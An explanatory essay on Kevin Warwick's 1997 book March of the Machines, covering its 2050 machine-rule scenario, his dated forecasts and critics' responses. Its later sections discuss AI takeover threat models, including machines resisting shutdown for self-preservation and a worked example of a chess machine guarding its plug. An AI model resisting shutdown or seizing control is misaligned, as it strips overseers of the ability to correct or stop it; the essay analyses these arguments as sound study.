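# Kevin Warwick's March of the Machines and its prediction of machine rule

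## What did Kevin Warwick predict in March of the Machines?

*March of the Machines* is a popular book on robots and artificial intelligence by Kevin Warwick, an English engineer who was then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. Century, a London publisher, published it on 6 March 1997 with the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. Warwick argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and then rule them, and that people needed to act before it was too late. Much of the book covers the history of robotics and the small wheeled robots that he and his colleagues built at Reading. Its best-known chapter is a short one set in 2050, when machines run the world and work human beings to death in camps.

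Warwick was 43 that spring and had come to the subject from control engineering, which involves making machines and industrial processes measure and correct their own behaviour. He had left school at sixteen to become an apprentice in telephone exchanges, taken a degree in electrical and electronic engineering at Aston University in his twenties, and then earned a doctorate in computer control at Imperial College London. At Newcastle University in the early 1980s he worked on a robot that had to inspect a pot of mixed parts, choose one and pick it up. He became professor and head of department at the University of Reading in 1988. In an interview with Abram (2019), *Professor Kevin Warwick*, he recalled a department of about seven academics with too few students, which he had to revive by making the course more interesting and bringing in research money. He therefore wrote as a practising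 engineer whose job also rewarded publicity. Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*, a profile for Times Higher Education, thought he clearly loved the attention his ideas had brought him.

Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in people, animals and machines, a definition close to the one Warwick gave in Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999). Its basic idea is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off; a person reaching for a cup watches the hand and corrects its path. The same kind of description fits both, so cyberneticists get used to treating a brain and a computer as systems that take in signals, make decisions and act. Warwick did not think brains and computers were alike, however. He preferred the term "machine intelligence" for abilities that may differ in kind from human thought and still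 exceed it. He told Abram that cows, spiders and robots are all intelligent in different ways from humans.

### One book under two titles

The book has been published under two titles. On 3 September 1998, eighteen months after the hardback, Arrow published a paperback called *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998), with the milder subtitle *Breakthrough in Artificial Intelligence*. In a review of the same name for the cybernetics journal Kybernetes, Andrew (1999) described it as a "slightly revised version" of the earlier book. Several critics cite this edition, and Warwick referred interviewers to it. The University of Illinois Press later issued an American paperback, *March of the Machines* (2004), which restored the original title but kept the milder subtitle. If the revisions were as slight as Andrew says, an objection to one edition will nearly always apply to the others.

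The publishers' descriptions changed more. In its copy for the hardback, Century said that Warwick had built robots with the brain power of a wasp and that robots "could be as intelligent as humans" in ten years. Another blurb for the same edition gave a range of ten to fifty years. Arrow dropped the ten-year figure and wrote only that robots might soon be more intelligent than humans "in some ways". Illinois gave no dates. The ten-year figure comes from the blurb, and publishers have good reason to make claims stronger in sales copy, so it should be attributed to Warwick only if it also appears in his own words.

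### Three claims

Warwick summarized his argument in *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), an article published in Times Higher Education the day after the book came out. He argued that people hold the top position on earth only because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster, and that they will therefore lose it to anything more intelligent. Across the article, the book and his interviews, his argument consists of three separate claims, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the next.

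Warwick first predicted that machines would match human intelligence and then surpass it. He wrote that they would reach a level comparable to that of humans "in the not too distant future". A machine whose abilities match a person's across most intellectual tasks is usually called a human-level machine. Warwick conceded in the article that machines might never think exactly as people do, or be conscious in the way people are, but he denied that this would stop them from being more intelligent. He expected them to become far more intelligent than people because of these differences.

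The second claim is that such machines will dominate. Warwick expected a takeover, in which machines gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. Beating every human player at chess or doing a bank's sums faster than its clerks would not count as a takeover. He wrote that human beings should be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets.

Warwick's third claim is that people must act before this happens. The claim does not appear in the article, which he ended by advising readers to enjoy being top dog while it lasted. The clearest call for action in 1997 is in Century's description of the book, according to which he proposed an urgent treaty to limit the spread of such machines. But Warwick had also called for action himself. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reports that he told the British Association in September 1995 that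 people would fall behind unless they found ways to add extra power to their own brains, and that society should prepare itself now. In 1999 he told Salon that connecting machine intelligence to the human brain was "a race against time".

### Life in 2050

In chapter 2, "In the Year 2050", Warwick turned the second claim into a scene. Much of what circulates online comes from a long excerpt that Fehlinger (1999) copied from the 1998 Arrow edition for an internet mailing list, in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*. The wording may therefore differ slightly from the 1997 hardback.

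Warwick describes this future in the present tense. Machines keep many humans as general labourers. People can follow orders, though slowly and only in a very limited vocabulary, and they are useful on rough ground and for climbing into irregularly shaped places. The machines castrate them to remove the sex drive and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers sleep in camps that Warwick compares to the Soviet gulag, with very little artificial light and just enough heat to keep them alive.

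The machines choose labourers at birth and put them to work at the age of 12. Labourers do hard physical work for almost 16 hours a day, with short breaks for feeding. They are at their best by about 18. Most are worn out by 27 or 28, and the machines send them to an incinerator, though a few strong ones last into their early thirties. The machines also incinerate labourers who have a fairly serious illness or whose job a younger human could do much better. A few "wild humans" still exist. Most live underground much of the time, because the machines occasionally fill whole regions with poisonous gas to kill any people there.

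Warwick models the machines' treatment of humans on farming. In the excerpt, he argues that humans are animals and that machines treat them much as humans treat other animals. Andrew also took him to mean that machines exploit people as people have exploited farm and draught animals. He added that in a later chapter Warwick suggests machines might hunt humans for sport or stage gladiatorial combats. Warwick had already made the comparison with animals at the 1995 meeting, where he asked how people treat less intelligent animals and said nobody could rely on robots to be nicer than that.

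In the 2050 chapter, the machines kill a great many people, but they keep the useful ones and go on selecting new ones at birth. The book therefore describes a takeover in which a large human population survives under machine rule. Nelson (1997) described it differently in *The rise of robo sapiens*, a newspaper piece from the January before publication. He told readers that the book predicted a Terminator scenario "that ends the human race", a reference to the film in which machines try to wipe people out.

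The ages in the chapter also suggest that machines took over well before 2050. A labourer who goes to the incinerator at 28 in 2050 was born in 2022. If machines picked that baby out for the camps, they were already in charge in 2022, only 25 years after the book came out. The strong labourers who last into their early thirties move the date to the late 2010s. In 1995, however, Warwick had forecast that a computer would be able to match some human thinking abilities within 50 years, and that a takeover could begin by the end of the following century, around 2100. He may have brought his estimate forward by about 75 years in eighteen months, but it seems much more likely that he did not work out the chapter's dates with any care. That is a reason not to treat 2050 as a calculated date.

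### A forecast or a worst case?

Critics have disagreed about whether the chapter is a prediction or only describes a possibility. Andrew called it a "worst-case" scenario, and in summarising the whole book he wrote only that machines *may* soon surpass human intelligence and that this *could* end human dominance. Whitby and Oliver (2000), in *The possibility of robot domination*, wrote instead of Warwick's "predictions for the year 2050", although they found him more cautious about the pace of progress than Hugo de Garis, another researcher who forecast rule by machines. In a companion section, *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, they complained that such writers fail to distinguish what is possible from what is inevitable. Marshall, introducing an interview in the trade paper Computing, wrote that humans "could be at the mercy of computers by 2050".

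Finney (1999) read the chapter more harshly in a mailing list reply to Fehlinger's post. He agreed that such a world was possible but saw no reason to cast machines as the villains. He pointed out that people have done all of these things to other people, and that a human dictatorship would have far more historical precedent. He found it just as easy to imagine people enslaving intelligent machines. He considered the chapter a polemic whose only purpose was to demonize machines, rather than a forecast or a worst case.

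Andrew's label is the most favourable to Warwick, but it is hard to find in the text. In the excerpt, Warwick does not qualify his account of the camps with "might" or "if", and he concludes, "So this is the picture of the world in 2050." He comes closest to Andrew's phrase in the 1995 report, where he described machines taking over as "the worst outcome". Even there, he counted any takeover as the worst case, whatever form it took.

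And by 1997 he had stopped talking about the takeover in that way. "Before long our reign will come to an end", he wrote in the Times Higher Education article, where he also compared humanity to a firm heading for bankruptcy. Swain quotes him from the book to the same effect: "The human race will be as outmoded as the dinosaurs." Near the end of the book, on page 301, comes the starkest version: "All the signs are that we will rapidly become merely an insignificant historical dot." Nobody writes like this about an outcome they regard as one of several. (The word "certain" does occur in the article, but Warwick attached it to something weaker, namely that machines will keep getting more intelligent.)

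These passages do not describe the same future as the 2050 chapter. Comparing humans to dinosaurs or to a dot in history does not fit a future in which machines keep them as labourers. In the article, Warwick mentioned farms and pets, which are different fates again, and pets would live better than the labourers. In every version, people stop being in charge. The most sensible reading is that Warwick forecast the end of human dominance, which in 1997 he thought close to certain, and used the camps to illustrate how bad life after it could be. Andrew is right about the details of the chapter, but his label would be wrong for the whole book. A fair test of the forecast is whether machines reach human level and then gain lasting control, regardless of whether the camps exist in 2050.

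This is a little too generous to Warwick. He chose to write the illustration as a plain report with a year in its title, so a reader could reasonably take it for a prediction.

If the end of human dominance were certain, a treaty or any other precaution would be pointless. The third claim therefore makes sense only if the first two describe what will happen if people go on as they are. Warwick rarely stated this condition in 1997, but his later wording better allows for it. In *Kevin Warwick*, an interview from around the time of his first chip implant, he told Christopher that something more intelligent and more powerful than people would "most likely, be in the driving seat". He told Salon it was "more than likely" that intelligent machines would surpass people at some point, and then asked whether anything could be done about it. Twenty years on, he described two futures to Abram: a good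 one in which people link their brains to artificial intelligence, and a bad one in which they do not and lose control of the machines, then their lives.

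## Was he right that machines would soon match human intelligence?

Warwick gave conflicting dates for when machines would match human intelligence. In 1995, Connor reported, he allowed 50 years for a computer to match some human thinking abilities. According to an undated Tech Monitor item relaying the Daily Telegraph's coverage of a British Association conference, he said robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years. In November 1996 he told Reuters that people were "all right for the next 10 years" but that things would then start to get worrying, and that the consequences could be apocalyptic after 15 to 20 years.

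Warwick's remark to Reuters gives some support to the ten-year figure in Century's sales copy. He treated ten years as the point where trouble might begin, but he did not say that machines would reach human level by then. The claim about insects is more clearly his own. In The Irish Times' *Futurist says we may be gone for our chips*, he argued that anything is possible if you can build a robot with the brain power of a wasp. The promise of a cat-level robot within five years comes from another blurb for the hardback. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Mark Bishop, a former colleague at Reading, attributes the same sequence of insect, cat and human to the book itself, but with "soon" in place of the dates.

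| Claim | Where it appears | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have the brain power of an insect | Hardback blurbs; Warwick in The Irish Times | 1997 |
| Robots have the brain power of a cat | Hardback blurb (within five years) | 2002 |
| Robots could be as intelligent as humans | Century's copy (in ten years) | 2007 |
| Robots are more intelligent than humans | Hardback blurb (in ten to fifty years) | 2007–2047 |
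| Computer brains have at least roughly the power of human brains | Warwick to Salon in 1999 (in 20–30 years) | 2019–2029 |

What Warwick meant by "machine" and "intelligence" affects how to score these predictions. Andrew notes that Warwick used "machine" and "robot" interchangeably and meant both to include things like computer networks that trade on the stock market, so software without a body counts. Andrew also found that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. By that definition, nobody could test whether machines had become intelligent without waiting to see whether they took over, a problem that the ordinary standard for a human-level machine avoids.

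### Why he expected machines to pull ahead

Warwick argued mostly by listing things that machines already did better than people. He told Salon that computers were ahead in speed, mathematics, memory and logic, and asked in what ways the human brain would stay ahead. He also noted that people perceive only narrow bands of light and sound, whereas a machine can have sensors for ultrasound, infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and gamma rays. In his newspaper article, he pointed out that a network can spread intelligent decision-making over a wide area. According to Andrew, the book emphasizes that machines and networks can expand indefinitely while the brain has little room to grow.

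These are good reasons to think that a machine with general ability would quickly outdo people, but they give little support for expecting one by any particular date. A desktop computer in 1999 did sums faster than any human and had a far more reliable memory, but it could not follow a conversation or cross a cluttered room. Andrew similarly objected that the observation about expansion does not settle how machines and brains compare, and that Warwick underestimated how much more flexible biological adaptation was than anything machines had yet shown.

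### The Seven Dwarfs

Warwick relied on the Seven Dwarfs, a group of small robots built at Reading, as evidence that machines could learn. Each had three wheels, measured about six inches across and weighed about 600 grams. Four ultrasonic sensors measured the distance to nearby objects. Goldbaum's *Robot Teachers*, a report for the University at Buffalo's newspaper, quotes Iain Goodhew, a Reading doctoral student, as saying that the team had built in two rules, that it is good to go forward and that it is good to move away from objects. The rules didn't specify which movements would achieve these results, so each robot had to find them by trial and error.

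Andrew describes later versions of the robots that looked for a charging station when they needed one, exchanged simple signals, behaved as a group, and improved over successive generations through an imitation of natural evolution. Some followed a leader that had already learned to avoid the walls.

The best-known demonstration took place on Friday 15 November 1996 (Salon's article puts it in 1998). A robot called Bashful in Reading and another called Happy in Buffalo, New York, took turns as teacher and pupil. Each communicated by radio with a computer in its own laboratory, and the computers exchanged data over the internet. As the pupil, Happy stood still while it received data from Bashful. It then moved erratically, but soon glided around its enclosure without touching the cardboard wall. At one point it started bumping into the wall, perhaps because of a slippery floor or dust on its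 wheels. It soon slowed down, which Goldbaum took as a sign that it was adapting. Switching a robot off erased everything it had learned from the other.

Warwick told Reuters that the trial was "a major breakthrough for machinekind" and the first time one robot had programmed another. Mohammed Safiuddin, the Buffalo engineer who worked on it, said the robots displayed "a very simple form of intelligence". By 1999 Warwick was calling it "a fairly simple demonstration that robots do learn and adapt".

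The more modest descriptions are right. Nobody had programmed the specific movements that kept Happy off the wall, so the robots did learn something. The trial also showed that one machine could pass on what it had learned as data, in moments, which no person can do with a skill. AI companies now depend on this advantage whenever they copy one trained model onto thousands of computers. But people had chosen the sensors, the two rules and the task of avoiding walls. According to Tech Monitor, Warwick also stressed that nobody could predict what the robots would do next. Unpredictability is weak evidence of intelligence, since rolls of dice are unpredictable too. The University of Illinois Press went much further in its blurb, which credited him with robots that "behave as they wish with regard to human beings".

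None of this gave Warwick grounds for a date. Bishop calls the mistake the "first step fallacy", a term from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the moon, but it will never get there by climbing trees. Andrew says the book does acknowledge an enormous gulf between the Dwarfs and machines that could challenge people. To support a date, it also needed to estimate how wide that gulf was.

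### How far is it from a bee to a cat?

Neuron counts give a rough estimate for the cat, but only as an illustration, because they are a crude measure of what an animal can do.

According to *Arthropod spatial cognition* (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020), a worker honeybee's brain has about 810,000 neurons, which is towards the high end for an insect. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) estimated about 1,215 million for a cat, based on a single animal. That is about 1,500 times as many as the honeybee has.

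By the usual rule of thumb, computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of between 2^(60/24) ≈ 5.7 and 2^(60/18) ≈ 10 in the five years (60 months) the blurb allowed, but the step requires a 1,500-fold increase. That would take about ten and a half doublings, or 16 to 21 years, which would move the cat-level robot from 2002 to between 2013 and 2018.

The claim also fails under other reasonable assumptions. If only the cat's cerebral cortex counts, at about 250 million neurons, the step shrinks to roughly 300-fold and still takes 12 to 17 years. Starting from a fruit fly makes the step larger. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji, Potter and Louis, 2021) reports about 199,000 neurons in the fruit fly brain, so the cat has around 6,100 times as many.

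Pfeffer and Wolf equate a human brain with about 100,000 bee brains. Ten years of doubling gives only a 30- to 100-fold increase, so Century's ten-year figure is far too short. A 100,000-fold increase takes 25 to 33 years. Counting from 1997, that gives a date between 2022 and 2030, which is very close to what Warwick told Salon.

I wouldn't read much into the match, however, because Pfeffer and Wolf warn that absolute neuron counts provide little information about an animal's cognitive power.

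The calculation also depends on a robot in 1997 already having a bee's abilities, which it did not. Honeybees find their way over several kilometres, learn the colours, scents and shapes of flowers, and tell their nestmates where the food is, while the Dwarfs avoided walls. More computing power would not have closed that gap unless someone also worked out what software to run.

### The protest of December 2000

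Many AI researchers disliked Warwick's forecasts, and the dispute became public when he was invited to give the Christmas Lectures for 2000 at the Royal Institution, a scientific body in London. The lectures, a series for young people that Channel 4 was to broadcast, were his biggest platform. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000), Simon Colton and the committee of Britain's largest AI society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, objected that Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view and that he did not speak for the field. They compared people who make such predictions to astrologers. Their own policy was to make no predictions about the long-term future of AI and to work on automating particular tasks, such as proving theorems and finding protein structures.

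Warwick dismissed the complaint, saying the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science", according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, said the institution had received 28 complaints, some of which looked remarkably similar. Rayner, a reader who had attended all the lectures with his youngest son, wrote in to say the lectures were balanced and thought-provoking, not sensationalist.

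Like most of the dispute, Rayner's letter provides no evidence about the forecast, though it is good evidence about the lectures. Colton and the committee showed that Warwick was in a minority, but they gave no technical reason why machines would not reach human level by his dates. The society declines to make forecasts, so it is badly placed to say that Warwick's is wrong. Warwick did not defend the dates in his reply either.

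### Two hundred years away?

Mark Humphrys, an AI researcher, gave reasons to doubt that machines would soon match human intelligence. In Humphrys (1997), *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, a talk given five months after the book came out, he agreed with Warwick that researchers should build machines modelled on animals. He argued that AI had begun at the wrong end. Chess had proved easy for computers and walking extremely hard, and evolution took 3 billion years to produce apes but only about 2 million more to produce language. Researchers would therefore have to build a convincing animal before they could build a person. He saw no obvious way to get there from the robots of the day, which fell over and bumped into walls, and he thought the field might have one or two hundred years left to run.

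Humphrys also doubted that anyone could raise an intelligent machine alone in a laboratory. He argued that people become intelligent among millions of others like them, and that a planet full of humans has no room for machines to develop their own culture. In *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* (2000), he suggested that most human intelligence resides in culture, including books and machines, and asked whether even a robotic chimpanzee would exist by 2100.

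Both men were wrong about how machines would advance. The large advances came from language models, which developers train to predict text using an enormous body of human writing, then train further on particular kinds of task. These models did not go through a stage of animal-like intelligence first. Humphrys's point about culture looks better in hindsight than his timetable does. He saw that machines lacked a culture, but he assumed they would have to create their own, when developers could train them on ours.

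Twenty years later, Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, based the case for doubt on different evidence, the field's own successes: Deep Blue at chess, Boss at driving, Watson at a quiz game and AlphaGo at Go. Each was excellent at one task and useless at the others. Bundy, who cited Warwick's book among the warnings he rejected, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, along which AI progresses unevenly, and is not a single scale on which each species has a place. He did not rule out general AI, but he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon. He forecast a "zoo" of diverse machines, each suited to its task.

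That forecast has turned out to be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI describes general-purpose models from the same family designing new proteins, though with some help from specialised models. Models of this kind also write software and hold conversations, so they are not a collection of single-purpose programs.

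Bundy's argument that intelligence has many dimensions holds up much better, and it also counts against Warwick. A sequence from insect to cat to human depends on intelligence having a single scale, but language models have reached research mathematics without acquiring a cat's balance.

### Understanding and insight

Bishop makes the more fundamental objection that some human abilities are beyond any computer, however long engineers work at it, and he gives three arguments for this.

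One concerns consciousness. While a program runs on a given input, the computer passes through a series of states. Bishop argues that one can match that series to the changing states of any physical object, such as a rock or a cup of tea. If running the program were enough to produce experience, the cup of tea would have the experience as well. He finds this absurd, and concludes that no program produces consciousness just by running. (He mentions with evident disbelief that Warwick's group had claimed its robots were "as conscious as a slug".)

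He discusses understanding using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The person could answer perfectly without understanding a word. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols, which is all a computer does, is not enough for understanding.

The argument about mathematical insight comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose holds that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, while a computer bound by the system cannot prove it. Critics usually reply that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and people have no sure way to know that about a complicated enough system.

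Warwick could have accepted the arguments about consciousness and understanding without changing any of his predicted dates. He had already conceded that machines might never be conscious as people are, and Searle's room gives perfect answers. Only the argument about insight implies a limit on what machines can do, and mathematics has since provided a hard test of it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

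This does not refute Penrose's logic, since a theorem proved in Lean is not one of Gödel's unprovable statements. But it leaves very little of the practical gap that Bishop expected in mathematics. Bishop also predicted that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than the AI alone. The Riemann proof partly fits this prediction. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Another result from that autumn fits less well. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that overturned a central conjecture of computer science.

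### The dates, one by one

Warwick's claim about insects was false when Century published it, at least if brain power means what an insect can do with its brain. A robot that avoids walls can do only a small part of what a wasp can.

The cat claim failed in 2002 and is still doubtful now. Physical robots have improved. In 2007, ten years after Humphrys had joked about robots falling over, sixteen school teams steered humanoid robots through an assault course at the Science Museum in London, an event the University of Reading (2007) had announced beforehand. Robot vacuum cleaners and driverless taxis, both of which he foresaw, are now in ordinary use, and legged robots can walk and run. But a cat can hunt, climb and look after itself in a place it has never seen, and no robot on the market comes close to doing all three.

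Human-level robots did not arrive in 2007 either. Around a year later, the University of Reading was showing a robot steered by living brain cells in a dish, which tried to avoid objects and had not yet been taught anything else. That project had started from scratch with a new kind of controller, so it does not represent the whole field, but nothing elsewhere was near human level at the time.

Warwick's range of ten to fifty years ends in 2047. His prediction will probably turn out to be correct, but a range that spans forty years is easy to get right.

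The forecast Warwick gave Salon is his most impressive. With three years of the window left, AI models match or beat experts across a wide range of intellectual work, which is most of what "human-level" requires. Some leading researchers would still say the threshold lies ahead. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Even on Legg's view, Warwick's window looks about right, and it was far closer than Humphrys's estimate of one or two hundred years.

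It is harder to say how much credit he deserves for this. He was right that machines would learn things nobody had programmed into them, and that their intelligence need not resemble ours. But he expected machine intelligence to grow out of small robots like the Dwarfs, and it did not. Within about five years, he also gave estimates of 10, 15, 20 to 30 and 50 years, a range so wide that one was likely to be close.

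## Would more intelligent machines take control?

Machines could surpass people at almost everything and still leave them in charge. Whitby and Oliver (2000) therefore distinguished overtaking, in which machines pass people in ability, from taking over. For example, a society of advanced machines that kept away from humans altogether would have overtaken them without controlling them. Whitby and Oliver thought a takeover was possible but neither inevitable nor probable.

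Warwick thought that overtaking would lead to takeover. Put together from his article, his interviews and accounts of the book, his argument has five steps:

1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent.
2. Anything more intelligent than people will dominate them in turn.
3. Competition for profit and military advantage leads people to hand decisions to machines.
4. Some machines have, or develop, a self-preservation goal, so they resist shutdown.
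5. People depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off.

Warwick repeated the comparison with animals more often than any other part of his argument, but it is the weakest part. His points about competition, self-preservation and dependence describe how machines might gain control, and they could be true even if the comparison is wrong.

Some researchers dismissed the prediction outright. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm called such ideas "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took them seriously. Most of Warwick's other critics answered him in more detail.

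### From animals to people

Warwick returned to the comparison in a later book, *QI: The Quest for Intelligence*. "The sword of life is intelligence", he wrote, adding that people had lived by that sword in their dealings with other creatures and would die by it at the hands of robots. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000) reproduces the passage.

Andrew found that the book mostly uses "intelligence" to mean the power to dominate, which he compared to defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. If the word means that, the more intelligent side always dominates by definition, but it doesn't follow that a machine that is merely very good at mathematics or planning would dominate. Don Braben, who reviewed the hardback for New Scientist in May 1997, also complained that Warwick had not clearly defined the concept at the centre of his thesis.

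In *QI* (2000), Warwick gave a better definition of intelligence, calling it "a complex multi-dimensional facility". This avoids the earlier circularity but also rules out any simple ranking. A machine could be far ahead of people on some dimensions and behind on others, so he would have needed to say which dimensions bring control.

Warwick also supplied a counterexample to his own premise. He wrote in his 1997 article that if a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power were born, people could probably drop it in the Thames at night and sleep soundly. So even an enormous lead in intelligence is not enough when the other side already holds the power. He told Christopher that people dominate through intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". That is more sensible, but it leaves open how machines would get the power, which the comparison with animals cannot explain.

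Whitby and Oliver attacked the premise from another direction in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, pointing out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies and that other things matter at least as much in gaining power. This is true, but the differences in intelligence between people are fairly small. The cleverest member of a parliament is only a little more intelligent than the others, whereas a farmer is far more intelligent than the cows the farmer controls. When the gap is that wide, intelligence probably does bring power, given time and some means of acting.

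According to *The possibility of robot domination*, the British policy researcher Perri 6 held that machines would also have to learn an enormous amount about the real world, exercise judgement and act together. He thought judgement required reasoning by analogy, and that purely rational agents would find it harder to cooperate than agents with shared values. Machines could therefore meet his conditions only by becoming "machine persons" who took a full part in human society. They would then gain any power by means that people normally consider legitimate, so it would not be a takeover. Lyons (2000), in *Study offers glimpse of robotic future*, reports that Perri 6 considered the likelihood of machines seizing power somewhat overstated.

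Whitby and Oliver agreed that the knowledge would be expensive to acquire, but did not agree that this made a takeover impossible. In a note to their paper, Whitby (2000) cites experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. The results suggested that some moral behaviour is entirely rational, and that programmers could therefore build it into a machine.

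Perri 6's conditions have held up poorly. Developers have since given models a great deal of real-world knowledge by training them on human writing, and AI agents now work together in teams. Machines that took part in society would also not necessarily gain power legitimately, since army officers take a full part in human society and some of them stage coups.

### Handing over decisions

Warwick's examples of delegation come from finance and war. In his article he conceded that a network that could not act on the physical world could take over only banking, the stock exchange and trade. Andrew thought the greatest threat might come from systems of this sort. A trading network pursues a goal and works without human checks for the sake of speed.

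Warwick imagined a military defence system that answers an attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighters without human action. If its owners then made it intelligent, it might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had an intelligent system of its own. The war would become a chess game between machines, with humans as the pawns, and the side with the more intelligent system would win.

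In Warwick's military example, machines could come to rule without anyone wanting them to. Each side takes people out of the decision to fire because a side that waits for a general's approval will fire second. Warwick told Salon that people would be "crazy and stupid" to let machines influence the running of the world, but his example shows why sensible people might do it.

Whitby and Oliver's remedy does not really deal with this pressure. *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* recommends failsafes, ethical programming and, perhaps most importantly, humans as final arbiters. Whitby and Oliver saw no reason why people would not adopt these measures, since they thought most people in power had "the right stuff". But waiting for a human decision takes time, and traders and armies compete on speed. Rivals would have to agree to a rule that slows them all down, which is presumably why Warwick, according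 to Century's blurb, proposed a treaty. Perri 6 came closer to the problem in *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I*, where he asked which decisions people should delegate to machines.

John Durant, reviewing the hardback for the New Statesman in April 1997, entirely rejected Warwick's prediction of machine rule. He saw the computers of the day as expressions of human power and wrote that "we use the machines; they don't use us." That was plainly true in 1997, but it is less reassuring about a system that acts too fast for its owner to check.

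Delegation is still far from a takeover. Stock exchanges close every evening, and a firm that dislikes what its trading program did that day can withdraw it before morning. People would lose control permanently only if the machines resisted or if people could not do without them.

### Why would a machine resist?

Two months before the book came out, Warwick told Nelson that a machine with intelligence comparable to ours "will decide it doesn't want to be ordered around". He did not explain where such a wish would come from. Whitby and Oliver considered this the most important omission in nearly all writing on the subject. They asked why robots would make the great effort needed to gain power over people, and suspected that writers who predicted this were projecting human motives onto machines.

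Durant pointed to Warwick's account of the 1996 match between Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match. Warwick wrote that Deep Blue had "let Kasparov win", having already shown him which of them was the better player. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, and nothing in that process could have led it to lose on purpose. Durant said the book contained many such claims and that he could not tell how seriously Warwick meant them.

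A critic named Donaldson made a similar point in a reply to Warwick, which Fehlinger summarized for the mailing list. Donaldson argued that intelligence does not automatically bring desire, and that people could program even very powerful computers to be more obedient than any slave and to consult humans about anything outside their assigned work. Bishop also holds that robots have no goals of their own.

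Whitby and Oliver overstated their case, however, when they wrote that Warwick cited no factor except intelligence. Andrew, who reviewed the same 1998 edition, reports that the threat comes from machines with a goal of self-preservation, which people might give them or which they might evolve. According to one summary, Warwick argued that machines might not intend to take over at first, but that those which modified themselves towards a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist being turned off. This resembles natural selection. If many machines alter their own programs, the ones still running later are those whose alterations made them harder to switch off.

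The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more general answer eleven years after Warwick. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes several drives that he expected in AI systems with widely different goals, including a drive toward self-protection. His simplest example is a machine with the goal of playing good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while very smart people kept arguing vociferously against it.

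For example, suppose the machine expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner unplugs it. Protecting the plug would take time in which it could have won 10 games, and would succeed half the time. Trying is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 games, so a machine whose only goal is to win games should try, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its owner.

Warwick partly anticipated this. He saw that a machine could become dangerous without hating people, and that the worry was its resistance to shutdown. But he treated self-preservation as an extra goal that some machines would have, whereas Omohundro derived it from the goals machines already have. A cruise missile, which Andrew mentions as a weapon likely to have a built-in regard for its own survival, shows the difference. The missile needs to survive only so that it can reach its target and blow itself up there.

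Survival could also become an end in itself, which is closer to Warwick's phrase. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way this might happen. Suppose people want a system to shut itself down, but its training leads it to treat the steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves. The system may then keep taking those steps and never shut down, because that would end the reward.

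Omohundro's argument also has limits. In the chess example, suppose the designers had also made the machine count disobeying its owner as a loss of 600 games. Protecting the plug would then be worth 490 − 600 = −110, and the machine should let the owner pull it. More generally, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Omohundro allowed for this in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on his website, Self-Aware Systems, which describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on Omohundro's argument, acknowledges that the argument establishes an incentive and does not predict what a machine will do.

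Even if machines resisted shutdown, they might not try to rule people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that in the usual argument for an AI catastrophe, resistance to shutdown explains why people could not stop machines that were already trying to disempower them. That resistance is no reason to think machines would try. A chess machine, for example, has a use for electricity but no obvious reason to put people in labour camps.

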